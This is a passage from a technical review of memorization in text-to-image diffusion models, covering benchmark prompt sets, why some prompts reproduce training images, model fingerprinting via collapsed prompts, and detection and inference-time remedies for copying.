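Kim and No examined the list in 2026 and found that many of its prompts are unreliable as examples of memorization. Some produce a copy only with particular seeds. Others produce severely degraded images, or images that match a training image other than the intended one. Their examples include "document,print,preview icon" and "33 Screenshots of Musicians in Videogames". They don't report how many prompts have each fault.

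Such prompts can distort an experiment. Suppose that a model copies images for 50 of 100 prompts, with an average SSCD score of 0.9, and produces unrelated pictures for the other 50, with an average of 0.1. The overall average is 0.5. A remedy that lowers the first group only to 0.7 brings the overall average down to 0.4. The remedy then appears to work, although all 50 copies still score above the usual threshold of 0.5. Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026), in *You Don't Need All That Attention*, therefore kept only prompts with a score above 0.7 for their main tests.

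The release has 86 exact copies and Webster's paper only 71, probably because the release counts some images more than once. The figures for Stable Diffusion 2 support this explanation. The release has 4 exact and 215 template prompts for that model, while the paper reports 4 exact and 21 template copies, so about ten product captions lead to each template. Hong and colleagues counted the distinct images behind Webster's prompts and found 25 for Stable Diffusion 2 and 17 for DeepFloyd IF, matching the totals in Webster's table.

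The figures for Stable Diffusion 1 agree less closely. Hong and colleagues count 111 distinct images for Webster's prompts, not 153, perhaps because they treat images with the same layout as a single image.

### A stricter set of 458 prompts

Kim and No wanted to study cases in which the model copies a single training image regardless of the seed. They kept the 86 exact cases and added 372 prompts from MemBench, the collection by Hong and colleagues. They added a prompt only if it reproduced one particular training image and its pictures from ten fixed seeds all scored at least 0.5 on SSCD.

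The rule requires all ten seeds to produce a copy. A prompt that produces a copy with 90% of seeds has a 0.9^10, or about 35%, chance of passing, so the rule rejects most such prompts. The resulting set consists almost entirely of prompts with cross-seed collapse, and the average LPIPS difference between pictures from different seeds is only 0.04. The set is good for studying complete collapse, but findings from it may not apply to template copies or to prompts that copy only occasionally.

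The results vary considerably with the choice of prompt set. Kim and No tested their remedy, which alters the padding, on three sets. The average similarity to the original output was 0.08 on the 458 prompts, 0.16 on MemBench and 0.39 on Webster's full list. The weaker result on the full list is partly to be expected, because that list includes template copies and the remedy targets a mechanism that Kim and No studied in exact copies.

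### How MemBench found its prompts

Hong and colleagues began each search with a sentence of only blanks and replaced words one at a time to raise the one-step score. They generated 100 pictures for each promising prompt and looked for a source on the web only if at least 20 of the pictures formed a group of similar images. The search therefore tends to miss prompts that produce a copy with fewer than 20% of seeds.

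Starting from blanks, the researchers needed about 2.1 hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU, to find each new memorized image. Scoring 13 million prompts written by real users and testing the best 200 took 5.7 hours per image.

Most of MemBench's 3,000 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1 come from a second stage, in which the program made about 20 variants of each known prompt. Some of the starting prompts were Webster's, so MemBench is not an independent check on Webster's list. By the researchers' count, the 3,000 prompts lead to 151 distinct images, about a third more than the 111 for Webster's list, which is about one-ninth as long.

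The variants are also less reliable than the term "trigger prompts" implies. Without any remedy, only 45% of the pictures Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from them had an SSCD score above 0.5. According to Kim and No, the prompts for Stable Diffusion 2 are not public, which limits the benchmark's use on that model.

### What a rerun has to fix

Two researchers can use the same prompts and still disagree about which ones the model copies. Most studies generate pictures with DDIM, a sampler that adds no new noise after the start, at 50 steps and a guidance scale of 7.5. They differ in the number of pictures and in the rule for calling a prompt memorized:

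| Study | Model versions | Pictures per prompt | Rule or measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and No | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 | 10 | All pictures score at least 0.5 (for added prompts) |
| *How Diffusion Models Memorize* | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, RealisticVision | 20 | At least one picture scores above 0.7 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 | 4 | Prompt scores above 0.7 |
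| Hong and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 10 | Share of pictures that score above 0.5 |

The rule for counting a prompt as memorized can matter more than the threshold. If a prompt produces a near-perfect copy with 10% of seeds, it has an 88% chance of counting as memorized under the rule in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, which requires only one good match among 20. Under Kim and No's rule, the chance is one in ten billion.

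The guidance scale has a large effect too. In the main experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the average similarity to the training image was between 0.74 and 0.88 with a scale of 7.5 and no remedy. In a test with a scale of 1, it was 0.57. A study that doesn't state its guidance scale could therefore report less copying without having changed the model. The exact model version also matters, because results for "Stable Diffusion 2" come from version 2.0 in some papers and 2.1 in others.

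Even fixing these settings may not be enough. Hong and colleagues and Kim and No both tested a remedy by Wen and colleagues on MemBench prompts, with its main parameter set to 3. Hong and colleagues report a similarity of 0.18, even though they took the best match among ten pictures for each prompt. Kim and No report an average of 0.79. Hong and colleagues compare pictures with the training image, while Kim and No compare them with the model's original output. This difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because a picture that scores 0.79 against the original output has hardly changed. The two groups probably ran the remedy differently.

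Most of the training images needed for comparison are still available, but each study has recovered a different subset. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026), for example, used 430 prompts with publicly available images. Anyone repeating the comparison should therefore publish the list of prompts for which they had an image.

A new search for copied images is harder than a rerun. Hong and colleagues wrote in 2024 that others could no longer repeat Webster's search, or the earlier one that generated 175 million pictures, because LAION was inaccessible. Their method treats the web as the training set instead, but a match on the web doesn't prove that the image was in the training data.

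### Collapsed prompts as fingerprints

If fine-tuned models inherit their parent's copies, a prompt that collapses in one model could show that another model descends from it. Huang and colleagues turned this into a test for model owners who suspect that someone else is selling a modified version of their model. The test needs no training images because it only measures how similar the suspect model's pictures are to one another.

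The owner first selects four prompts that collapse strongly in the original model. The suspect model then generates four pictures from each, 16 queries in all. The test averages the SSCD scores of all pairs of pictures from the same prompt, and then averages over the four prompts. For comparison, the owner measures the same kind of similarity for 50 ordinary prompts on the original model. The test statistic is

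t = (s − μ) / (σ · √(1 + 1/50))

Here s is the suspect model's average, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the ordinary prompts. A standard table gives the p-value for t, which is the probability of a similarity at least this high if the four prompts behaved like ordinary ones. The result counts as a match if p is below 0.0001, which requires s to be about four standard deviations above the mean.

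For prompts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the unmodified model and two models derived from it, version 1.5 and RealisticVision, each gave a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰. Deliberate, another fine-tuned version, gave 6.5 × 10⁻⁸, so its fine-tuning had weakened the collapse without removing it. The test also identified Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 after their weights were stored less precisely or up to 30% of them were deleted. Four methods meant to prevent copying, such as rewriting the prompt or adjusting the starting noise, did not prevent a match either.

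With white-box access, the owner can use a program to adjust the text embeddings directly, instead of using natural prompts, until the first few denoising steps lead to similar latents from every seed. This version recognised 26 of 27 modified models. It missed only a version of DeciDiffusion, a smaller model, that could no longer produce meaningful pictures after the researchers deleted 30% of its weights.

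These experiments provide much less evidence about false alarms. The test with text prompts compared only two unrelated models, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, which gave two chances for a wrong match. Neither produced one, but a method with a 78% false-alarm rate would still make no errors in two trials 5% of the time. The tiny p-values show that the prompts behave unlike ordinary prompts, but they don't measure how often an unrelated model would collapse on the same prompts.

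In Webster's table, DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney both reproduced some of the same training images as Stable Diffusion 1 when given the same prompts, although neither is described as a descendant of it. A fingerprint made from these shared prompts could wrongly identify one of them as a stolen version of Stable Diffusion 1. The owner would first need to test the prompts on many independent models and discard any that also cause collapse in those models.

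A controlled experiment by Huang and colleagues supports the idea that collapse is partly specific to each model. They trained four small diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture, data and schedule, changing only the random seeds used in training. All four saw the same 500 images about ten times as often as the rest. The four inputs that collapsed most strongly in each model gave consistent pictures in that model but much more varied ones in the other three.

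Chance in training influences which images a model reproduces most rigidly, even when the data are identical. If prompts that produce copies from one model produce none from another, the second model may still have memorized different images from the same data.

### Similar pictures from independent models

Two models can also produce nearly the same picture when neither has copied anything. In *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues trained two denoising networks on sets of photographs with no image in common. Each network reproduced images from its own set when the sets were small, but when they were large enough, both networks turned the same starting noise into almost the same picture, which was in neither set.

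*The Emergence of Reproducibility and Consistency in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) found similar agreement between models with different architectures and training procedures, provided they started from the same noise and used a sampler that added no more noise later.

Such a sampler adds no randomness after the initial noise. If two networks have learned the same general patterns from different photographs, they make similar predictions, so they turn the same noise into similar pictures.

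The agreement probably doesn't extend to every detail. *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (Asthana and Belagiannis, 2026) cites work by Pavlova and Wei in which independently trained networks diverged significantly at the end of the process, when little noise remains and the network fills in fine detail.

Two matching pictures from different models are weak evidence of copying if both models started from the same noise, because the models may only have learned the same patterns. In that case, changing the noise will change the picture in both models, but if both have memorized the same photograph for that prompt, the picture will stay the same. This objection doesn't apply to Webster's results, because they rest on a comparison with training images.

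### Newer and closed models

Zhao and colleagues tried Webster's 500 prompts on Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a different type of network, a transformer, for denoising. Only 39 prompts gave an SSCD score above 0.3, and the images they produced are not necessarily copies, since 0.3 is well below the usual threshold for a copy. They tested remedies on these prompts because there was no better set, and described this as the first such test on Stable Diffusion 3.

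This low number shows that Stable Diffusion 3 does not share most of the older model's copies. The test could have missed other images that Stable Diffusion 3 memorized, because the researchers selected no prompts for it. Hong and colleagues ran their own search on Stable Diffusion 3 and report it in an appendix, but their main count of confirmed images covers only Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, DeepFloyd IF and RealisticVision.

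The evidence on SDXL, a larger successor to the early versions, is even more indirect. *Steering Away from Memorization* tested a remedy on SDXL but found few verified examples of memorization, so it fine-tuned the model on 51 of Webster's image-caption pairs to make it memorize them. This can show whether a remedy works on SDXL's architecture, but not what the released model had memorized.

Huang and colleagues also produced collapse in Stable Diffusion 3 and in PixArt, another transformer-based model, by adjusting the text embeddings. They did not test natural prompts on either model. They argue that some collapsed prompts will survive even in carefully cleaned training data and that four are enough for a fingerprint. This is plausible, but they have not yet shown it on these models.

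Kim and No wrote in 2026 that nobody had systematically examined memorization in FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3. In their tests with product phrases, Yarkoni and colleagues found some template copies in Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and Midjourney 6.1, but they reused phrases that had worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The evidence on closed services comes mainly from these tests and Webster's 100 prompts for Midjourney v4. Outsiders cannot run a white-box search on such services or check their training data.

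Even in 2026, most research on detecting and preventing copies therefore relies on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Asthana and Belagiannis tested their detection method only on versions 1.4 and 2.0, following what they call the standard protocol. *Steering Away from Memorization* used versions 1.4 and 2.1 and RealisticVision, as well as the fine-tuned SDXL. Kim and No call version 1.4 "the canonical benchmark" and chose it because most earlier studies had used it.

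Testing on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is reasonable for comparing methods, but it means that few researchers build prompt lists for newer models, and without those lists the next study has to use version 1.4 again. The counts on newer models may be low because the training data is better, or because no one has searched those models for copies. On Stable Diffusion 2 and DeepFloyd IF, searching the model directly at least doubled the number of known copies. A similar search on SDXL or FLUX would be the most direct way to test whether the same is true of those models.

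## Why some prompts lock onto a training image

Repeated training images are the best-known cause of copying, but they can't fully explain it. In the mass-generation search of 2023, researchers used the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images as prompts and recovered only about a hundred images. Copying also depends on caption wording, guidance, the length of training and how the text encoder fills unused positions.

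### Repeated images

Training reduces the average error over all examples, so an image that appears 100 times counts 100 times as much as one that appears once. But the most repeated images on the web are often logos or product photographs with stock captions, so it is hard to tell whether a model copies them because of the repetition, the kind of image or the caption.

*From Modes to Memories* describes an experiment in which only the number of repeats changed. The researchers trained one model on CIFAR-10 with 64 of its images repeated between 2 and 800 times, and another on the same images without repeats. Of 50,000 pictures from the model with repeats, 16,605 (about a third) were copies of the 64 images. The repeats made up only about a fifth of the training examples, so the model produced these images more often than their share of the data.

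The researchers also measured how stable each image is in the network by fixing the noise level, giving the network the image and feeding its output back in 50 times. An image's critical scale is the highest noise level at which the picture stays close to the original. Images that appeared once had a median critical scale of 0.142, about the same as images the model had never seen (0.137). Images repeated eight or more times had medians between 1.04 and 1.43.

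For an idealized network that fits its training data perfectly, the paper derives an approximate formula:

critical scale ≈ d / √(2 · ln(1/θ))

Here d is the distance from the image to the rest of the data, and θ is the image's share of the training examples. Going from 8 to 800 copies should therefore raise the critical scale by a factor of about 1.4, and the measured factor was 1.38. Going from one copy to eight should raise it by only about 11%, but it actually rose more than sevenfold. This is probably because the real network, unlike the idealized one, had not learned the details of images that appeared only once.

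In another experiment, the researchers added pictures to a set of 10,000 images and then generated 100,000. The added pictures appeared in the output only if the training set contained about eight copies of them. This number probably doesn't apply to Stable Diffusion, where most of the images from the mass-generation search had at least 100 near-duplicates. Some unusual images, such as coloured digits among photographs, had a high critical scale after appearing only once, but the model never generated them, so a search that relies on generated pictures would miss them.

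### Images that repeat with their captions

Webster compared groups of duplicates that lead to exact copies with randomly chosen groups from the two million most duplicated images. In the groups that lead to copies, a much larger share of the duplicates had the same caption. This helps explain why so few duplicated images produce copies. If an image appears on 1,000 web pages with 1,000 different captions, no single caption is strongly linked to it.

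Template images, by contrast, had relatively few duplicates in this analysis, because each photograph shows a different carpet in the same furnished room. If the comparison ignored the carpet, the room would probably count as highly duplicated. A filter that compares whole images therefore leaves many of these photographs in the training set.

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, tested how captions affect copying. They searched eight million LAION entries for groups of at least 250 nearly identical images and found about 50 groups, with 45,000 images in total. They then prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 with forty captions from each group. The model copied images from some groups, but only those whose captions were also similar.

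### Controlled tests of captions

Somepalli and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on small datasets to separate the effects of images and captions. They used SSCD to score how similar each generated picture was to its closest training image, and reported the 95th percentile, the score that only the most similar 5% of pictures exceed.

One dataset was Imagenette, which contains photographs from ten classes. The researchers trained separate models with four kinds of captions:

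- the same caption, "An image", for every photograph
- a caption that names the class
- a description written by BLIP, an image-captioning model
- six random tokens, different for each photograph

The model trained on identical captions copied least, and the one trained on BLIP descriptions copied most. Random tokens led to less copying than the descriptions, so a caption seems to work best as a cue when it is specific and matches the image. Training the text encoder along with the denoising network increased copying further.

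They also fine-tuned the model on 10,000 LAION images. Without any duplication, the similarity score was 0.638. Repeating some images together with their captions raised it to 0.663, but repeating images with varied captions lowered it to 0.576. The lowest score, 0.420, came from training without duplicates and randomly choosing a caption for the image each time, either the original or one of 20 BLIP descriptions.

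Variety in captions can increase copying if every image has its own caption, because the network can then predict the image from the text, but it can reduce copying if one image has many captions, because the network is trained on each pairing less often. The type of caption may also have affected the results of the LAION experiment. Original captions often contain names or product codes, while BLIP generates general descriptions that could fit other images.

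These experiments used much more repetition than Stable Diffusion's original training. Training ran for 100,000 steps of 16 images each, so the model was trained on each of the 10,000 images about 160 times, even without duplicates. The results show which captions make copying more likely, but not how much copying they cause in a model trained on billions of images.

Somepalli and colleagues also found more copying of simple images, with correlations of about −0.3 between complexity and similarity. Complexity would account for only about a tenth of the variation in similarity scores. Part of the effect may come from SSCD, the model used to score similarity, since the researchers found that it wrongly matched some pictures that had simple textures.

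### How the padding carries a caption

Kim and No examined which parts of the encoded caption the denoising network uses. They took their 458 prompts that reliably produce exact copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4, changed some of the 77 text embeddings and generated the pictures again. "Blanking" an embedding means replacing all its numbers with zeros. The scores below are average SSCD similarities to the picture generated from the unmodified embeddings, which for these prompts is a near-copy of a training image.

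| Change to the text embeddings | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Blank the end marker | 0.95 |
| Replace the padding with the end marker's embedding | 0.85 |
| Replace the words and end marker with the average padding embedding | 0.50 |
| Replace the words and padding with the end marker's embedding | 0.49 |
| Blank the words | 0.42 |
| Blank the padding | 0.07 |
| Blank the end marker and padding | 0.04 |

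Blanking the padding destroys the match, even though the prompt's words and end marker remain. Blanking the words affects it much less. Kim and No also swapped embeddings between two prompts. Swapping only the end markers had no visible effect, but swapping the padding as well produced the other prompt's picture.

Some prompts lock onto a training image because Stable Diffusion 1.4 fills unused prompt positions by repeating the end marker. CLIP's training shaped the original end marker's embedding to represent the whole text, and each repeated marker receives nearly the same embedding because it also comes after the full prompt. The denoising network then gets dozens of near-copies of the caption's summary.

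If a prompt has 20 tokens and all 77 embeddings match a patch of the picture equally well, the end marker alone would receive 1/77 of the attention, or 1.3%. Together with its 55 repeats, it would receive 56/77, or 73%. The repeats' large share also explains why blanking only the original end marker changes almost nothing.

The words matter more than Kim and No suggest. They describe scores near 0.5 as a minimal visual difference, but 0.5 is also their cut-off for counting a picture as a copy, and 0.42 is below it. The comparison is also uneven because most of these prompts are short, so blanking the padding empties far more positions than blanking the words. Filling the padding with exclamation marks, which Kim and No propose as a remedy, is a fairer test because it leaves no position empty. The similarity still falls to 0.14.

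Earlier studies of "trigger" words found that changing a single word can also prevent a copy. This is compatible with the padding results, because the encoder computes the end marker and padding embeddings from the prompt's words, so changing one word changes all of those embeddings.

Padding seems to strengthen the link between a caption and an image that the network has already memorized. But it can't explain which prompts lead to copies, because version 1.4 pads every short prompt in the same way and most short prompts produce new pictures. Other researchers have looked for the link in individual neurons or attention heads of the denoising network, mainly to switch those components off.

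### Why Stable Diffusion 2 makes fewer exact copies

Webster found 71 exact copies from Stable Diffusion 1 and 4 from Stable Diffusion 2. Webster attributes the drop to the developers' use of image fingerprints to remove duplicates before training. Kim and No consider the padding the main reason, because version 2 has a new text encoder, OpenCLIP, which pads with exclamation marks. They believe the developers chose OpenCLIP for better performance and reduced copying by accident.

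The results for template copies support Webster's explanation. Deduplication should remove most repeated images but leave template images such as the rooms with different carpets, and template copies fell from 45 to 21, a much smaller drop than for exact copies. If padding were the main cause, both would probably have fallen by a similar proportion, because captions for template images are short too. The prompts on Webster's list for version 2 average about 21 tokens, which leaves more than 50 positions for padding. The padding change may have contributed to the overall decline, but it doesn't explain why exact copies declined so much more.

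Kim and No's experiments on version 1.4 provide only indirect evidence on this question, because they changed the padding after training. They show that this network depends on repeated end markers. A network trained with exclamation marks as padding might have linked the same images to the words or to the single end marker.

Stable Diffusion 2.1 already has the new padding, but it still learned to copy when Somepalli and colleagues fine-tuned it. Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization*, also fine-tuned version 2.1, using 10,000 LAION images, and a large share of the training prompts then produced images with similarity scores above 0.5. Neutral padding may reduce copying, but it does not prevent it when the model sees the same images often enough.

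OpenAI found separate evidence that deduplication reduces copying. It retrained its image generator on deduplicated data before releasing DALL·E 2, then repeated its search for copies with 50,000 training prompts and found none. This doesn't show whether deduplication had the same effect in Stable Diffusion, where the data and the text encoder changed at the same time.

To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train four models that differ only in these two respects. The table shows how many exact copies each explanation predicts:

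| Training data | Padding | If deduplication is the main cause | If padding is the main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| With duplicates | Repeated end marker | Many | Many |
| With duplicates | Exclamation marks | Many | Few |
| Deduplicated | Repeated end marker | Few | Many |
| Deduplicated | Exclamation marks | Few | Few |

Testing the models in the two middle rows would decide between the two explanations. Neither Webster nor Kim and No trained such models, and training them at full scale would be expensive. A smaller experiment could use part of LAION with a known number of planted duplicates. It should also include template images, because the two explanations differ on those too. On the present evidence, deduplication is the better explanation for most of the decline in exact copies.

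### The attraction basin

Different seeds start from different noise but can still end in the same picture, and a link between the caption and the image doesn't fully explain why. Jain and colleagues describe an *attraction basin*, a set of intermediate states from which guided denoising almost always ends close to one particular training image. They compare the basin to a funnel that takes in almost any noise at the start and narrows as denoising proceeds.

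Guidance can pull different seeds towards the same training image because it multiplies the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt. For a memorized prompt, the prediction with the prompt points towards that image whatever the noise, while the prediction without it depends much more on chance patterns in the noise. The difference is therefore large, and at a guidance scale of 7.5 every step moves the picture strongly towards the training image.

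To test this, Jain and colleagues began denoising without guidance and switched it on later. One of their prompts was the headline "Here's What You Need to Know About St. Vincent's Apple Music Radio Show". The time-steps count down from about 1,000 to 0, in jumps of 20. When they switched guidance on at step 779, the model still copied the training image, but at step 759 it produced a different picture. By then, the noise had apparently developed into a layout that the prompt could no longer turn into the training image.

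The difference between the two predictions dropped sharply at about the same point. For ordinary prompts it was low from the start. When guidance was on throughout, the difference for memorized prompts stayed high to the end, which suggests the picture never left the basin. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the drop came at different steps depending on the prompt and the seed, around step 800 in one example and 650 in another. In the version fine-tuned on 10,000 images, it came at about step 500 for all prompts.

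The experiment shows that early guidance can determine whether the model copies a training image or produces a new one, but it doesn't show that guidance creates the basin. Sharma and Martiniani reached memorized images of rooms in Stable Diffusion 1.4 without a prompt, by repeatedly adding and removing noise.

*From Modes to Memories* also found that some images remain stable without their captions. The researchers hid a quarter of an image and had Stable Diffusion 1.4 fill the gap with an empty prompt. For some images that the model is known to copy, it restored the missing part accurately. The network itself had therefore memorized these images, and the caption and guidance mainly help it reach them from pure noise.

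In *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories*, Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues (2026) studied basins in models that take no prompt. They define a basin more strictly, as a region in which no small disturbance of the remaining steps can prevent a copy. Jain and colleagues' pictures leave the basin when guidance is switched off, which is consistent with this definition because switching guidance off is a much larger change.

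Checking the definition would mean testing every possible disturbance, so Jaziri and colleagues looked for a sign that is easier to measure. They trained a model on 4,096 photographs of faces and calculated how strongly its output responds to small changes to the input in different directions. As the model generated a copy, the response in one direction briefly became much stronger than in all others, and then the responses evened out. After this point, disturbances had much less effect on pictures that were going to be copies. This pattern in the responses was weaker for new pictures, and it became stronger during training as the model copied more.

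### Training time and the size of the dataset

In theory, diffusion models should copy far more than they do. A network that minimised its training error perfectly would respond to a noisy image y with a weighted average of the training images x_i, where each weight is proportional to

exp(−‖y − x_i‖² / 2σ²)

and σ is the noise level. Suppose that two training images have squared distances of 1 and 2 from y. At σ = 1 the nearer one gets only about 1.6 times as much weight, but at σ = 0.2 it gets about 270,000 times as much. As the noise decreases, the average turns into a single training image. A perfectly trained model could therefore generate nothing but copies.

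Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, found that real models usually stop training long before they start copying training images. They trained small networks on greyscale 32 × 32 pixel photographs of faces, using training sets of 128 to 32,768 images. With a network of four million parameters, the pictures reached good quality after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the set. Copying began after about 300 steps per training image, which is 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and three million for 10,000. The period in which a model makes good pictures without copying therefore grows with the dataset.

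Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying begins later with larger training sets, even when every model sees each of its images equally often. They kept exposure equal by using the whole training set in every step. Their explanation is that networks learn smooth, general patterns first. The sharp corrections that distinguish one training image from another take longer to learn, especially when there are more images.

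*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports the same roughly linear delay. In one experiment, two models were trained on separate sets of 2,048 faces. At first, the pictures they produced from the same noise grew more similar, but once copying began, the pictures diverged and moved towards each model's own training images.

Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, studied dataset size and conditioning, the information a model receives about each image. They counted a generated picture as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. A model trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images without labels produced no copies. When a model was trained on only 1,000 images, with ten times the usual training, more than 90% of its pictures were copies.

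The researchers then gave each of the 50,000 images its own label, which contained no information about the picture. More than 65% of the generated pictures were now copies. In a set of 5,000 images, assigning 1,000 labels at random raised the share of copies from about 10% to over 90%. Each label covered only five images on average, so the model in effect learned many tiny datasets. An image with a unique caption may similarly act as its own tiny dataset, even within a very large one.

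Gu and colleagues found about as much copying with random class labels as with true ones, while Somepalli and colleagues found less with random captions than with accurate descriptions. This may be because the class-label model learned a new embedding for each label during training. The random captions passed through a fixed text encoder, which may have made them harder to tell apart.

### What this means for large models

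Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, argue that large models rarely copy training images largely because the linear delay means training ends before copying can begin. Their own experiments used up to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, and they acknowledge that it is unclear whether all their findings apply to larger models and datasets.

A rough calculation supports their argument. At 300 steps per image, a model trained on 160 million images would start copying them after 48 billion steps. CompVis trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 for little more than a million steps. The estimate comes from a tiny network and could be wrong by a large factor, especially since Bonnaire and colleagues found that wider networks memorize sooner. But even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, training would have ended long before the model began to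 copy typical images.

This reasoning doesn't apply to images that appear much more often than the rest. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) describes models trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with some images duplicated. The models memorized the duplicated images but still produced new pictures based on the others. Stable Diffusion 1.4 probably behaves the same way. It is far from the point of copying most of its training images, but it may have passed that point for an image repeated many times with the same caption.

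A larger dataset alone is unlikely to stop copying. If a new web crawl doubles both the number of images and the number of times a film poster appears with the same headline, the poster's share of the data stays the same. Removing duplicates or varying their captions addresses the cause more directly.

The small-scale results are most relevant to people who fine-tune a large model on their own pictures, because their datasets are as small as those in the experiments. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 400 Imagenette photographs. The share of generated pictures that were copies was 22% when every caption was "a picture" and 47% when the captions named the class. With 2,000 photographs, both figures fell below 1%. A small version of LoRA, which trains a compact add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, produced no copies from 400 photographs. Jain and colleagues saw extensive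 copying with as many as 10,000 images, but those images had individual captions and the model trained on them for 100,000 steps.

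## Preventing copies at inference time

Deduplicating the training data addresses the main cause of copying, but most people who run Stable Diffusion can't afford to retrain it. They can still use inference-time remedies, which leave the weights unchanged and alter the prompt, the network's intermediate values or the sampling steps. Most of these remedies make the picture match its prompt somewhat less closely, so it can make sense to apply them only to prompts that are about to produce a copy.

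### Detecting a copy before it is finished

The simplest warning sign is a large gap between the noise predictions with and without the prompt, which means the prompt pulls the picture strongly in one direction. Wen and colleagues tested the size of this gap as a score after one denoising step. Guidance already computes both predictions, so checking the gap during generation adds almost no computation.

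*Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the entropy of the attention weights instead. For one patch of the latent, the entropy is −Σ a_i · ln a_i, where a_i is the weight on the i-th text embedding. If all 77 embeddings get equal weight, the entropy is ln 77, or about 4.3. If one embedding gets 90% of the weight and the others share the rest equally, the entropy is about 0.76. Memorized prompts tend to concentrate attention on a few embeddings, which lowers the entropy.

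A third signal is the sharpness of the model's probability landscape, in which likely images form peaks and a memorized image forms a very narrow one. At a distance d from the centre of a round peak of width σ, the slope of the log-probability is d/σ², so halving the width makes the slope four times as steep. The network's noise predictions estimate this slope, so the gap is sensitive to narrow peaks. *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes* (Jeon, Kim and No) also includes the curvature, which describes how quickly the slope changes but takes much more computation.

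Asthana and Belagiannis point out that real peaks are only approximately round, and only while there is a lot of noise. Near the end of denoising they are anisotropic, meaning much narrower in some directions than in others, and the size of the gap no longer separates memorized from ordinary prompts well. Its direction is more informative. If the picture is already heading for a training image, the prompt merely pushes it further the same way. The new score combines both signals:

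score = γ₁ · cos(prompt's contribution, unconditional prediction) at t ≈ 0 + γ₂ · gap at t ≈ T

Here t is the time-step, T is the first and noisiest one, and γ₁ and γ₂ are weights. Both terms use pure noise as input. For the first term, the program gives the network a time-step at which almost no noise would be left, which avoids running the denoising steps. The theory concerns latents that actually contain little noise, so the test results support the score better than the derivation does.

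The table shows these results for one noise sample per prompt. "Detected" is the share of memorized prompts the detector finds when it wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones, and the times are for ten prompts.

| Signal | AUC, version 1.4 | Detected, version 1.4 | Seconds, version 1.4 | AUC, version 2.0 | Detected, version 2.0 | Seconds, version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy | 0.846 | 11.6% | 0.05 | 0.848 | 0% | 0.07 |
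| Gap | 0.976 | 89.6% | 0.40 | 0.948 | 73.9% | 0.80 |
| Sharpness | 0.987 | 90.8% | 5.40 | 0.959 | 74.0% | 14.60 |
| Anisotropy score | 0.994 | 93.5% | 1.10 | 0.953 | 79.1% | 2.20 |

With four noise samples, sharpness and the anisotropy score are almost equally accurate. Sharpness detects 98.2% on version 1.4 and 89.5% on version 2.0, while the anisotropy score detects 98.4% and 89.0%. Sharpness takes about six to eight times as long.

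Detection rates vary a lot between studies, even though they all use Webster's 500 prompts as the memorized examples. With one seed, the gap detected 76% in the original tests by Wen and colleagues and 90% in the table above. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports only 34%. *Broken Memories* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 92% over the first three steps, compared with 85% for sharpness. The choice of ordinary prompts may explain part of the variation. With 500 of them, the 1% limit depends on the five highest scores, so a few unusual prompts can move it considerably.

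Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if copies are rare. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 leads to a copy. A detector that finds 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag about 11 prompts in every 1,000, ten of them ordinary. A remedy therefore has to be fairly harmless to ordinary prompts even if the operator applies it only to flagged ones.

### Changing the prompt or its embeddings

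Somepalli and colleagues proposed the easiest remedy, which is to insert a few random tokens from the vocabulary into the prompt before generating the picture. Another version inserts a random number no greater than one million.

Changing the prompt more prevents more copies but makes the picture fit the original prompt less well. Lian and colleagues tested four strengths of change on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Without any change, the average SSCD similarity to the training image was 0.51, and the CLIP score, which measures how well the picture fits the prompt, was 0.30. The weakest setting lowered the similarity to 0.29 and the CLIP score to 0.25, and the strongest lowered them to 0.10 and 0.20.

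Wen and colleagues keep the prompt's words and adjust its embeddings. The program encodes the prompt, draws the starting noise and computes the gap. It then calculates how each number in the embeddings affects the gap, changes the numbers slightly to shrink the gap, and repeats this until the gap falls below a chosen target. The model then uses the adjusted embeddings for the whole generation. Asthana and Belagiannis use the same procedure to reduce their own score.

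This adjustment needs more memory because the program has to trace the effect of the embeddings back through the network. Zhao and colleagues measured 12.7 GiB of GPU memory, compared with 6.2 GiB for ordinary generation. The adjustment is also made only at the start, and Huang, Zhang and colleagues show examples in which the picture drifts back towards the training image in later steps.

### Changing the padding

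Kim and No target the repeated end markers that fill unused prompt positions in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They change the tokenizer's padding token from the end marker to an exclamation mark, encode the prompt as usual, and set the embedding of the one remaining end marker to zero. The rest of generation is unchanged, and the method needs no detector or extra network evaluations.

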